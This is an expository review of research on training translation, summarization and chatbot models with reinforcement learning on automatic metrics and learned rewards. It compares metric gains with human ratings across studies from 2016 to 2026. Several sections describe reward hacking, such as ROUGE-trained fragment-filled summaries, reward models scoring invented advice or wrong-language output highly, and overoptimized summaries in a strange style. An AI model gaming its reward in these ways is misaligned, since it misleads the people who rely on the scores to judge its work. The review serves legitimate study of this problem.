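Reinforcement learning began only after supervised training had stopped improving the model. For English–French, with 36 million sentence pairs, supervised training took about six days on 96 GPUs. Reinforcement learning took about three more days and ended when BLEU on a development set levelled off. Unlike MIXER, it covered whole sentences from the start. The baseline reward for each source sentence was the average reward of 15 sampled translations.

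Training maximized a mixed objective, in which $y^*$ is the reference and $r$ is GLEU:

$$\alpha\,\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta}\big[\,r(\hat y, y^*)\,\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.017$$

The supervised term matters despite its small weight of 0.017, because log-probabilities are much larger in magnitude than GLEU scores, which are at most 1. If the model gives each word of a 25-word reference a probability of one third, the log-probability is about −27, and 0.017 times that is −0.47.

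The BLEU scores on the test sets were:

| Test | Supervised only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–French, eight models combined | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German, eight models combined | 26.20 | 26.30 |

The single-model figures are averages over eight models. English–German gained about 0.4 points on the development set, but the gain disappeared on the test set. Overfitting may be the reason, though Wu and colleagues don't test this. They had only 5 million sentence pairs for English–German, and during reinforcement learning they turned off dropout, a safeguard against memorizing the training data.

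Changing how the model searches for translations could also produce some of the French gain without reinforcement learning. Beam search tends to favour short translations, since every added word lowers the total probability. Google's version corrects for length and penalizes translations that skip parts of the source. On the French development set, these corrections raised the supervised model from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU, but the reinforcement-trained model only from 32.0 to 32.2. Reinforcement learning therefore added 1.7 points with plain beam search and 0.8, about half as much, with the corrected version.

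### The test with human raters

Wu and colleagues then had people fluent in English and French rate French translations of 500 English sentences. The raters saw four translations of each sentence side by side and scored every translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, supervised only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
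| Neural, with reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human | – | 4.82 |

Google left reinforcement learning out of the models it trained on its production data, because this test had raised doubts about whether it improved anything except BLEU. Those models produced the system's best-known result, about 60% fewer translation errors than the phrase-based system on major language pairs, without reinforcement learning.

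Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small, that the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU may not match human judgments of quality. Their results allow a rough check of the first two explanations. Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points, so at that rate another 0.81 BLEU points should have added 0.14 rating points. The paper doesn't report the spread of the ratings. If the rating difference between the two neural systems had a standard deviation of 1 point across sentences, a sample of 500 would put the true average difference between about −0.11 and +0.07, which excludes a gain of 0.14. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the range would be −0.20 to +0.16, and a gain of that size could have gone undetected.

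The rate may be too high. BLEU compares different kinds of system poorly, so a one-point difference between a phrase-based and a neural system may reflect a larger improvement for readers than a one-point difference between two versions of the same network. The small BLEU gain is thus a plausible explanation for the lack of better human ratings. Combining eight models does not explain why the gain was small, since it only reduced the gain from 0.97 to 0.81 points. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, later trained stronger Transformer models on BLEU and gained even less, between 0.2 and 0.4 points on three language pairs.

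Later evidence supports the third explanation, a mismatch between BLEU and quality. *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) lists how often metrics agreed with human judgements in that year's WMT contest, the main annual competition for translation systems. For whole systems, BLEU scored 0.663 and COMET-22, a neural network trained on human ratings, scored 0.833. For single sentences, BLEU scored 0.515, the same as a control metric that uses the reference but not the translation. The single-sentence result is relevant because reinforcement learning relies on scores for single sentences, although the systems in the contest were much better than Google's in 2016 and so harder to rank.

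The raters are another possible source of error. Wu and colleagues disagreed with some of the scores and observed that even fluent raters don't always understand a sentence well enough to judge its translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared the usual WMT ratings with detailed error marks and found that the ranking of automatic metrics changed completely depending on which of the two was the standard.

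So a flat rating is weaker evidence of metric gaming than a fall would be. An insensitive test can hide a small improvement or a small loss, and either could appear as the 0.02 difference in Google's ratings. It would not produce a clear fall, like the drop in readability when Salesforce trained a summarizer on ROUGE. Google's result was a good reason to skip three days of training, but it doesn't show that the training made the translations worse, or even that it failed to improve them.

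### A grammar score that people agreed with

A year later, a similar experiment had a different outcome. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to correct sentences by learners of English. Their reward was also called GLEU but is a different score. It resembles BLEU, with the same brevity penalty, but it also looks at the learner's original sentence. With $H$ for the system's output, $R$ for the reference, $S$ for the original, and $N(\cdot)$ for the number of n-grams that the texts share, the precision is

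$$p'_n = \frac{N(H,R) - \big[N(H,S) - N(H,S,R)\big]}{N(H)}$$

The bracket counts n-grams that the system kept from the original but the reference changed. Suppose a learner writes "she like the new school" and the reference is "she likes the new school". A system that changes nothing matches four of the five words but loses one match for keeping "like", so its single-word precision is 3/5. A system that writes "she liked the new school" gets 4/5. Leaving an error alone therefore lowers the score more than trying to fix it and failing, whereas ordinary BLEU would score the two the same.

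Sakaguchi and colleagues gave the model 600,000 supervised updates, then 600,000 with the reward, using 20 sampled corrections per sentence. The comparison model had 900,000 supervised updates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ranked the outputs for 200 test sentences, and a rating algorithm turned the rankings into scores:

| System | GLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences, uncorrected | 40.54 | −0.760 |
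| Supervised | 52.75 | −0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.98 | 0.111 |
| Human corrections | 62.37 | 1.565 |

On 200 development sentences, people also ranked the model trained on GLEU first among the automatic systems, and they put it and five other systems in the same order as their GLEU scores. The rankings agreed less closely on the test sentences, where one older system scored more than five GLEU points above another but people ranked it lower. Reinforcement learning raised GLEU by 1.2 points, not much more than Google's gain in BLEU. So a small rise in a score can come with an improvement that people notice, at least when they rank outputs directly.

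Several features of the task and the metric probably helped GLEU remain reliable. A good correction keeps most of the learner's words, so there are fewer valid alternatives than in translation, and the evaluation set covered some of them with four references for each sentence. Earlier research had also found that native speakers preferred GLEU's scoring to that of other grammar metrics. The formula also penalizes copying the input, which would otherwise be the easiest way to get a high score.

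None of this guarantees that the model will preserve the meaning. It turned "Fish firming uses the lots of special products" into "Fish shops use the lots of special products", which reads fairly well but is about something else. The supervised model wrote "Fish contains a lot of special products". The experiment also can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on the model's own outputs, which may help regardless of the reward.

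### Learned metrics and their blind spots

Metrics trained on human ratings later offered an alternative to counting shared words. COMET predicts how people would rate a translation, given the source and a reference. Quality estimation models do so without a reference, so translation systems can be trained on any text in the source language. These models also introduced a new way for systems to raise their scores without translating better.

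*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used such models as rewards in a simplified form of reinforcement learning. The system generated eight translations of a sentence, and supervised training then raised the probability of the one that the quality estimation model scored highest. The reward kept rising, but in several set-ups the translations got worse. For one Chinese phrase, the reward model gave 2.84 to the correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:". It gave 5.60 to a version that added invented advice, such as never to drink alone, and 4.58 to a translation into German instead of English. Such errors were rare at first, but they became more common because the system was trained on each one that scored highest.

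In the worst case, the score on BLEURT, a separate learned metric, fell from 59.4 to 41.4. The same model's COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6, even though many of its translations were in the wrong language. COMET is closely related to the reward model and probably shares its weakness, so a metric can fail as an independent check even if nobody trained on it directly.

He and colleagues fixed much of this by rejecting translations that were in the wrong language or had an implausible length. BLEURT then rose to 65.9 in the case that had collapsed. In another set-up, professional translators judged the result at least as good as the supervised model's for 92.5% of English–Chinese sentences and 87.3% of Chinese–English ones. Those figures include ties, so they are better evidence that the training did no harm than that it helped much.

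More recent metrics have similar flaws. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mending the Holes* that MetricX, a leading learned metric, scored a Korean output better than a Chinese one when the task was to translate into Chinese. In some language pairs, training on such scores led models to repeat the source sentence. Their repaired reward gives the lowest possible score to text in the wrong language and adds a bonus for matching the source's meaning word for word, with nothing missing or added. After one system was trained on the repaired reward, its average score from a Google model acting as judge rose from 57.25 to 67.03.

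BLEU would have given most of these failures low scores, since a German sentence or a paragraph of invented advice shares few words with a short English reference. BLEU typically errs by scoring a good paraphrase too low, while these learned metrics sometimes give a high score to something that isn't a translation at all. Scoring a bad output too high can do more damage in reinforcement learning because the model keeps producing whatever scores well.

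### Reasoning models trained on either kind of score

In 2025, researchers began to train translation models that write out some reasoning before they answer. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, compared BLEU, the quality estimation model COMETKiwi, and the sum of the two as rewards for the same 7-billion-parameter model. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several outputs and takes their average reward as the baseline, much as Google had done in 2016. The results for English–Chinese were:

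| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on BLEU raised BLEU by nine points and hardly changed the learned metrics, but for Chinese–English it lowered both learned metrics. Training on COMETKiwi raised the learned metrics and lowered BLEU by eight points. Feng and colleagues describe the translations trained on BLEU as more literal and those trained on COMETKiwi as freer. The mixed reward improved every score and raised BLEU more than the BLEU reward did. XCOMET wasn't used as a reward, but it is a learned metric from the same family as COMETKiwi. There was also no human evaluation, so it remains unclear which version readers would prefer.

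The reasoning made little difference. For English–Chinese, a version trained with the COMETKiwi reward but no written reasoning scored 69.62 on COMETKiwi, about the same as the version with both, while a supervised model scored 67.25. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), however, found that reasoning helped models translate, mostly in the case of a small model with 4 billion parameters.

Researchers still use overlap metrics as rewards. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) trained a legal translation model directly on chrF, which counts shared character sequences, and *Translation with Thought* (2026) tested BLEU alongside learned metrics. But researchers no longer treat a lower BLEU score as a failure. In *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026), supervised models got higher BLEU scores than models trained on COMET and language-model judges. The paper argues that BLEU underrates natural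 wording, and it relies mainly on COMET and language-model judges for evaluation. The criticism of BLEU is reasonable, but the model is then evaluated largely with the kinds of score it was trained to raise.

The organizers of WMT recognize a similar problem. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that automatic rankings may favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own translations. WMT's official ranking relies on human evaluation.

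Google's translation team provides the most useful recent human test. In *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the team first gave Gemma 3, a general language model, supervised training on translations. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that combined MetricX, chrF, a model that marks errors in individual phrases, a judge of naturalness and a general reward model. Professional translators then marked errors in ten language pairs, so a lower score is better:

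| Language pair | Gemma 3 | TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 |

Seven pairs improved, two stayed about the same, and Japanese–English got worse because the model mistranslated more names. MetricX scores had improved in all 55 language pairs on a different test set. For English–German, they indicated 27% fewer errors, but the professional translators found no improvement, much as happened with French in 2016. The comparison is with the original Gemma 3, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the supervised training before it. Still, these ratings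 show that a system trained partly on automatic metrics can improve for human readers in most languages.

### BLEU as a reward for chatbot answers

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether BLEU could replace a reward model, a network trained on human preferences, in teaching language models to follow instructions. They took about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared, and had several strong language models write reference answers. With five references, choosing the answer with the higher BLEU score matched users' preferences in 74.2% of cases, compared with 76.7% for a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for choosing the longer answer.

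Chang and colleagues then trained models on 5,000 prompts, using one reference answer for each. These are average scores on four benchmarks, with a language model as judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| Supervised | 40.0 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | – |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 32.2 |

The random-reward control barely improved Qwen, so the gain from BLEU depended on the scores and not just on more practice with its own outputs. Llama had already received supervised training on 50,000 examples from the same pool, and for that model BLEU did slightly worse than further supervised training. This may explain the contrast with Google. Qwen often failed to follow the instruction at all, so even a crude comparison with a good answer could separate its better attempts from its worse ones. Google's translation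 model had already learned all it could from its references, and the remaining differences between its translations were probably too subtle to detect by counting shared words.

In the small human evaluation, two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the one trained with a reward model in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second annotator preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of cases and may have preferred that model overall. As a side effect of training, the BLEU-trained Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word found in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues removed such openings before the comparison, so the annotators never saw them.

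## Salesforce's news summarizer: higher ROUGE, less readable text (2017)

Google's raters saw no improvement from training on BLEU, but no clear harm either. A year later, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) at Salesforce found clear harm from training a news summarizer on ROUGE. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, they reported that training on ROUGE alone gave the summarizer its highest ROUGE score but its least readable text. Mixing in supervised training lowered the ROUGE score somewhat, but made the summaries readable again.

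The main dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, pairs 287,113 training articles with the short highlights the news sites published with them. Articles average 632 words and punctuation marks, and summaries average 53, several times the length of MIXER's headlines. Neural summarizers of the time tended to repeat themselves at this length, so the Salesforce network keeps track of which parts of the article it has already used and which words it has already written. At test time, a rule also stops it from writing the same three-word sequence twice.

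### Self-critical training

The algorithm came from IBM, where Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, had developed it for describing photographs. For each article $x$, the model writes two summaries. It draws the words of the first, $y^s$, at random from its own probabilities. For the second, $y^g$, it takes the most probable word at every step, as in greedy generation. The loss is

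$$L_{\text{rl}} = \big(r(y^g) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y^s_t \mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},\,x)$$

where $r$ is the ROUGE-L score against the reference. If the sampled summary scores 0.40 and the greedy one 0.35, the bracket is −0.05, and reducing the loss makes the sampled words more likely. This is REINFORCE with the greedy summary's score as the baseline reward.

MIXER had to train an extra model to predict its baseline reward, whereas self-critical training only generates one more text. It also reinforces a sample only if the sample scores higher than what the system would write in actual use. On one captioning network, Rennie and colleagues raised the score on CIDEr, a caption metric, from 90.9 with supervised training to 104.9 with MIXER and 106.3 with their own method. On a stronger network, averaged over four runs, plain REINFORCE reached 110.4, a learned baseline reward 113.2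 and the self-critical one 113.8, so having a baseline reward mattered more than which one they used. They could also drop MIXER's gradual schedule without hurting performance.

As with MIXER, the choice of metric made a large difference. When Rennie and colleagues trained on METEOR, another caption metric, the METEOR score rose from 24.1 to 25.9 but CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5.

Self-critical training still gives every word in a summary the same credit, so the words in a broken phrase at the end of a 53-word summary get as much credit as those in a good opening sentence.

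### The mixed loss and its weight

Paulus and colleagues first gave the model ordinary supervised training. From there they trained one version on the reward alone and another on a mixed loss:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma\,L_{\text{rl}} + (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{ml}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

Here $L_{\text{ml}}$ is the supervised loss. Google had already used a mixed objective for single sentences, and Paulus and colleagues applied the idea to long summaries to keep them readable.

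The weight of 0.9984 on the reward mostly offsets a difference in scale between the two losses, as in Google's objective, so the supervised part is not negligible. If the model gives each word of a 53-word reference a probability of 0.2, the supervised loss is about 85. The reward loss multiplies a sum of similar size by the difference between two ROUGE scores. That difference may be only a few hundredths, and because it can be positive or negative, its effects partly cancel over many samples.

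Even with this weight, the reward has the stronger effect on any one update. A ROUGE difference of 0.05 scales the gradient for each sampled word by about 0.05, while the supervised term scales the gradient for each reference word by 0.0016. But the supervised term always moves the model towards human-written text, so its small effects add up. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) links the high weight to the Salesforce conclusion that ROUGE should not be the only objective. This link is doubtful because the high weight is on the ROUGE term and mostly reflects the different scales of the two losses.

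### Higher scores and lower ratings

For the human evaluation, Paulus and colleagues picked 100 test articles at random. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each article with the reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

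| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone raised ROUGE-L, the score it optimized, by 3.6 points on the full test set of 11,490 articles, but readability fell by 2.6 points on a ten-point scale. Relevance also fell, so the less readable summaries did not have better content.

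The paper doesn't report how much the ratings varied. But even if the difference between two systems had a standard deviation of 3 points from article to article, averaging over 100 articles would give the mean difference to within about 0.6. The drop in readability is far larger than that. The mixed model's advantage over supervised training is smaller, about 0.3 on both scales, so the mixed model may be better or only as good.

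Paulus and colleagues also trained models on summaries from the *New York Times*. The best supervised model scored 44.26 on ROUGE-1, the model trained only on the reward scored 47.22, and the model trained on the mixed loss scored 47.03. The mixed loss gave up much less of the gain on these shorter summaries, but the paper has no human ratings for them.

### How sentence fragments reached a score of 50

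One article in the paper is about the racing driver Jenson Button, whose car failed before the Bahrain Grand Prix. The summary from the reward-only model begins with two complete sentences, then breaks down. Its ROUGE-1 score is 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the supervised summary and 44.00 for the mixed one. Counting the words and word pairs that it shares with the 61-word reference shows where the score comes from:

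| Part of the summary | Words | Matching words | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opening sentences | 28 | 14 | 3 |
| "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." | 11 | 3 | 0 |

The balanced ROUGE-1 score is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The opening sentences alone would score 2 × 14 / (28 + 61) = 0.31. The next 14 words raise this to 0.52, and the whole summary scores 0.53. The published figure is slightly lower because the models wrote placeholders instead of names, which changes the count.

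Nearly all of the gain comes from one sentence of the reference, which says that Lewis Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of his team-mate Nico Rosberg at every race this season. The summary has most of these words but credits Button, who never started the race. ROUGE-1 would be the same if the two drivers' names were swapped. ROUGE-L, the actual reward, depends on word order, but it allows gaps and ignores sentence boundaries. The summary's nine words from "has" to "at" occur in the same order in the reference, so they all count and raise ROUGE-L from 0.22 to 0.37.

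The last 11 words are nonsense, yet they leave both scores almost unchanged. If $M$ words match, the output has $n$ words and the reference has $m$, the score is $F = 2M/(n+m)$. Adding $k$ words with $j$ new matches raises it whenever

$$\frac{j}{k} > \frac{F}{2}$$

When the score is 0.52, extra words therefore raise it if more than 26% of them match. Three of the 11 closing words (27%) match: "in", "races" and "and". The stray full stops don't affect the score because the standard ROUGE package ignores punctuation.

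The most common readability problem in the reward-only summaries was short, cut-off sentences towards the end. The ban on repeated three-word runs may have contributed by cutting off phrases the model would otherwise have repeated. But it can't be the main cause, because the same ban applied to the other two models.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. The inequality suggests a reason, if the reward was the same balanced score that the paper reports. ROUGE-2 scores are low, around 16, so added text raises the score even if as few as about 8% of its word pairs match. At a ROUGE-L score of 39, about 20% of the added words would have to match.

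### What the supervised term repairs

People almost never write a full stop after "Lewis Hamilton has". ROUGE barely changes when a sentence breaks off there, but the supervised loss rises, because any probability the model gives to the full stop is taken from the words people do write next. The KL penalty in later systems has a similar effect, but it keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself rather than to human text.

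The mixed model's summaries can be fluent but wrong. Its summary of the racing article includes the sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", but the article describes 11 races since Hamilton and Rosberg collided in Belgium the previous year. The supervised term can't make up for ROUGE's failure to detect such errors, because both compare the model with the same reference summary rather than with the article. The mixed model's higher relevance rating may mean that the reward helped it pick out important points, but a relevant summary can still be inaccurate.

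Mixed training also didn't fully fix readability. For *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had workers rate and correct summaries from several systems, including Salesforce's supervised and mixed models. One mixed-model summary about the television series *Mad Men* contains the stand-alone fragment "The Sopranos" and a sentence beginning "The in". Workers had to rewrite almost all of it. The summary appears in the paper as an example of a bad one, so it doesn't show how common such failures were.

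Chaganty and colleagues also measured how ROUGE-L scores correct content in question answering. Of 1,455 different answers, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5, while 1.3% were wrong but scored above 0.5. One wrong answer got a perfect score because the reference answer made the same mistake, saying that a mother can first feel her baby move at 37 to 41 weeks of pregnancy. They also describe an earlier summarization contest in which developers tuned their systems until their ROUGE scores matched those of human-written summaries, but human ratings hardly improved.

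The reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail are also flawed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that their paid raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. According to the paper's appendices, the opening sentences averaged 6.23 out of 7 and the references 5.54. The opening sentences are longer, but they still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for length, at 5.68. In 20 of 143 comparisons, the raters preferred them by at least three points. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point, often because the highlights assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. A model trained on ROUGE gets a higher score for reproducing such faults.

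### Learning the reward from 2,500 rated summaries

If ROUGE measures summary quality poorly, one alternative is to train a model on human ratings and use its predictions as the reward. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) did this with ratings collected by Chaganty and colleagues. The ratings cover 500 news articles, with five summaries of each, including the reference. Five workers rated each summary from −1 to 1.

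Böhm and colleagues checked the overlap metrics against these ratings. The rank correlation with human judgement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. They then counted a summary as good if it ranked in the top two for its article and averaged a rating of at least 0.5. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L classed as good met this standard. A random choice would have been right up to about 40% of the time, since normally at most two of an article's five summaries qualify. ROUGE is better at ranking whole systems, because averaging over many articles removes much of the error, but that doesn't help reinforcement learning.

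Their reward estimator reads the article and the summary and needs no reference. It uses BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers, and a small network that turns those numbers into a score $r$. For two summaries of the same article, the estimated probability that people prefer the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

If one summary scores a point higher than another, the predicted probability that it is the preferred one is 73%. Training adjusts the small network to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. On articles held out of training, the network's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, and 56% of the summaries it identified as good were good.

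To test the reward, Böhm and colleagues took an existing summarizer that selects sentences by reinforcement learning and then rewrites them with a separate network. They trained the sentence selector either on ROUGE, as in the original, or on the learned reward. Three people rated the results for 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3:

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Human rating | Preferred |
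|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The system trained on the learned reward scored lower on every ROUGE measure than the one trained on ROUGE, but raters clearly preferred its summaries. Six of the ROUGE-trained system's summaries contained repetition, compared with two of the other system's. Böhm and colleagues also made the new version stop at 1.2 times the length of the reference, to match the usual length of the original system's summaries, so the reward was not quite the only difference.

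In a second test, systems that only copied sentences summarized 30 articles, and five people rated the summaries. A system trained on the learned reward averaged 2.52, while two systems trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66. This comparison is weaker evidence for the learned reward because the systems differed in other ways, and the one trained on it also got a bonus for choosing any of the article's first three sentences.

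Böhm and colleagues needed ratings for only 500 articles, whereas supervised summarizers trained on about 287,000 reference summaries. But a learned reward can be no better than the judgements it is trained on. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and their summarizers learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The raters liked these summaries very much, but the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb that the models had learned to exploit.

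### ROUGE and a learned reward side by side

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix this by training the raters, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring their work. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The raters made 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained the reward estimator on these comparisons, using the same preference formula as Böhm and colleagues.

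Stiennon and colleagues then compared the learned reward with ROUGE using best-of-$N$ sampling. A supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters generated $N$ summaries of a post, with $N$ as high as 2,048. The researchers selected the summary that scored highest on either ROUGE or the learned reward, and raters compared it with the reference. Raising $N$ optimizes the score harder without further training, so the results don't depend on how well a reinforcement learning algorithm works.

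Choosing by ROUGE improved the summaries only at first as $N$ grew. The share that raters preferred to the reference peaked at a smaller $N$ and a much lower level than with any of the three reward estimators, then declined faster. ROUGE did worse even though it was calculated using the reference and the estimators' scores were not. Part of the reason is that the reference itself has a perfect ROUGE score, so maximizing ROUGE would only reproduce it, while a learned reward can give a better summary a higher score.

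*Learning to summarize from human feedback* also reports how often each measure agreed with a rater about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries came from the same model, and guessing would give 50%:

| Source of the summaries | Another rater | Largest reward estimator | ROUGE | Choosing the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
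| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Trained on the learned reward, 6.7 billion | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion, on news articles | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

ROUGE was only slightly better than guessing at predicting which of the supervised models' summaries raters would prefer, and no better than guessing on summaries from the improved model. On news, choosing the longer summary matched the raters' choices more often than ROUGE did. The reward estimator agreed with raters about as often as another rater did, even on news, which was not in its training data.

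The largest estimator was also sensitive to the kind of error in the racing summary. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher in 97% of cases.

Stiennon and colleagues trained their final models on the learned reward with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for their greater length. On the Reddit posts, these models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones, so judged by ROUGE alone, the training would have seemed to fail.

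Overlap metrics do better when the references are good and the texts differ more. Chang and colleagues, who trained chatbots on BLEU, found that ROUGE-L agreed with users' preferences about as often as BLEU did. BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time when its single reference came from a strong language model, but only 60.9% of the time when the reference came from a very small one. They compared answers from different chatbots, which probably makes the better answer easier to identify than when both texts come from one model. Even for chatbots, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found that training with a strong reward model gave better results on chat and creative writing than training on BLEU.

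### When the learned reward fails

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when a model optimizes the learned reward too hard. They trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. With light optimization, raters liked the summaries better than before. With further optimization, the predicted reward kept rising while the raters' preference fell, and eventually higher predicted rewards corresponded to worse summaries.

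The most extreme model wrote in a strange, uniform style. In one reference summary, a 28-year-old man from San Jose would like to learn gymnastics. The model's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The same misspelled "stubbornly postponees" appears in its summaries about a broken fridge and finding a job, and most of the published examples end with a swear word and a plea for help. The summaries still convey roughly what the posts were about.

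This model had a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model, where zero means that the two models have the same word probabilities. The two final models had divergences of 14 and 18. The KL penalty therefore did much of the same job in training on the learned reward as the supervised term had done in training on ROUGE.

A separate test suggests that the pleas for help may have come from an estimator that scored them too highly. The researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller estimator scored the version with the question higher in about 66% of cases, and the larger one in about 26%.

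## Whether the reward explains the gains: the dispute of 2019 to 2021

In most of the experiments described so far, training on a score raised that score, and the researchers credited the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested that explanation by giving every translation a reward of 1. BLEU rose almost exactly as much as with a real reward.

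### How sampling sharpens a policy

A policy gradient reinforces the words that the policy draws, and a trained translation model mostly draws words it already favours. Suppose the model has written "the committee will" and has three candidates for the next word. If each candidate has its own adjustable number, as in the earlier softmax example, the average REINFORCE step for word $i$ is

$$\Delta\theta_i = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

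where $p_i$ is the word's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. In this example $\bar r$ is 0.4:

| Word | Probability | Reward | Average step | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| convene | 70% | 0.5 | +0.07 | 73% |
| gather | 25% | 0 | −0.10 | 22% |
| meet | 5% | 1 | +0.03 | 5% |

The reward for "meet" is twice the reward for "convene", but the policy samples "convene" 14 times as often, so the probability of "convene" gets the larger boost. With enough training steps, "meet" would become the more likely word. But in practice, a system samples between 1 and 20 outputs at a time and goes through its data at most about a hundred times. In ten samples, this policy has a 60% chance of never producing "meet".

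With a constant reward, $r_i$ equals $\bar r$ for every word, so the average step is zero, but individual steps are not. If the reward is always 1 and the step size is 1, drawing "convene" raises its probability from 70% to 80%. Drawing "gather" or "meet" cuts the probability of "convene" to 38% or 52%, but those two words are drawn only three times in ten. Most updates therefore raise the probability of the word that was already most probable. A word that gains probability is then drawn more often, so over a long run the policy tends to settle on one word, usually the one that was most probable at the start. Choshen and colleagues use the term "peakiness effect" for this sharpening of the policy's probabilities, which requires no information from the reward.

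### Minimum risk training aims at something else

Minimum risk training was a popular alternative to REINFORCE. It draws a set of candidate translations and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Choshen and colleagues proved with a counterexample that this method does not always maximize the expected reward.

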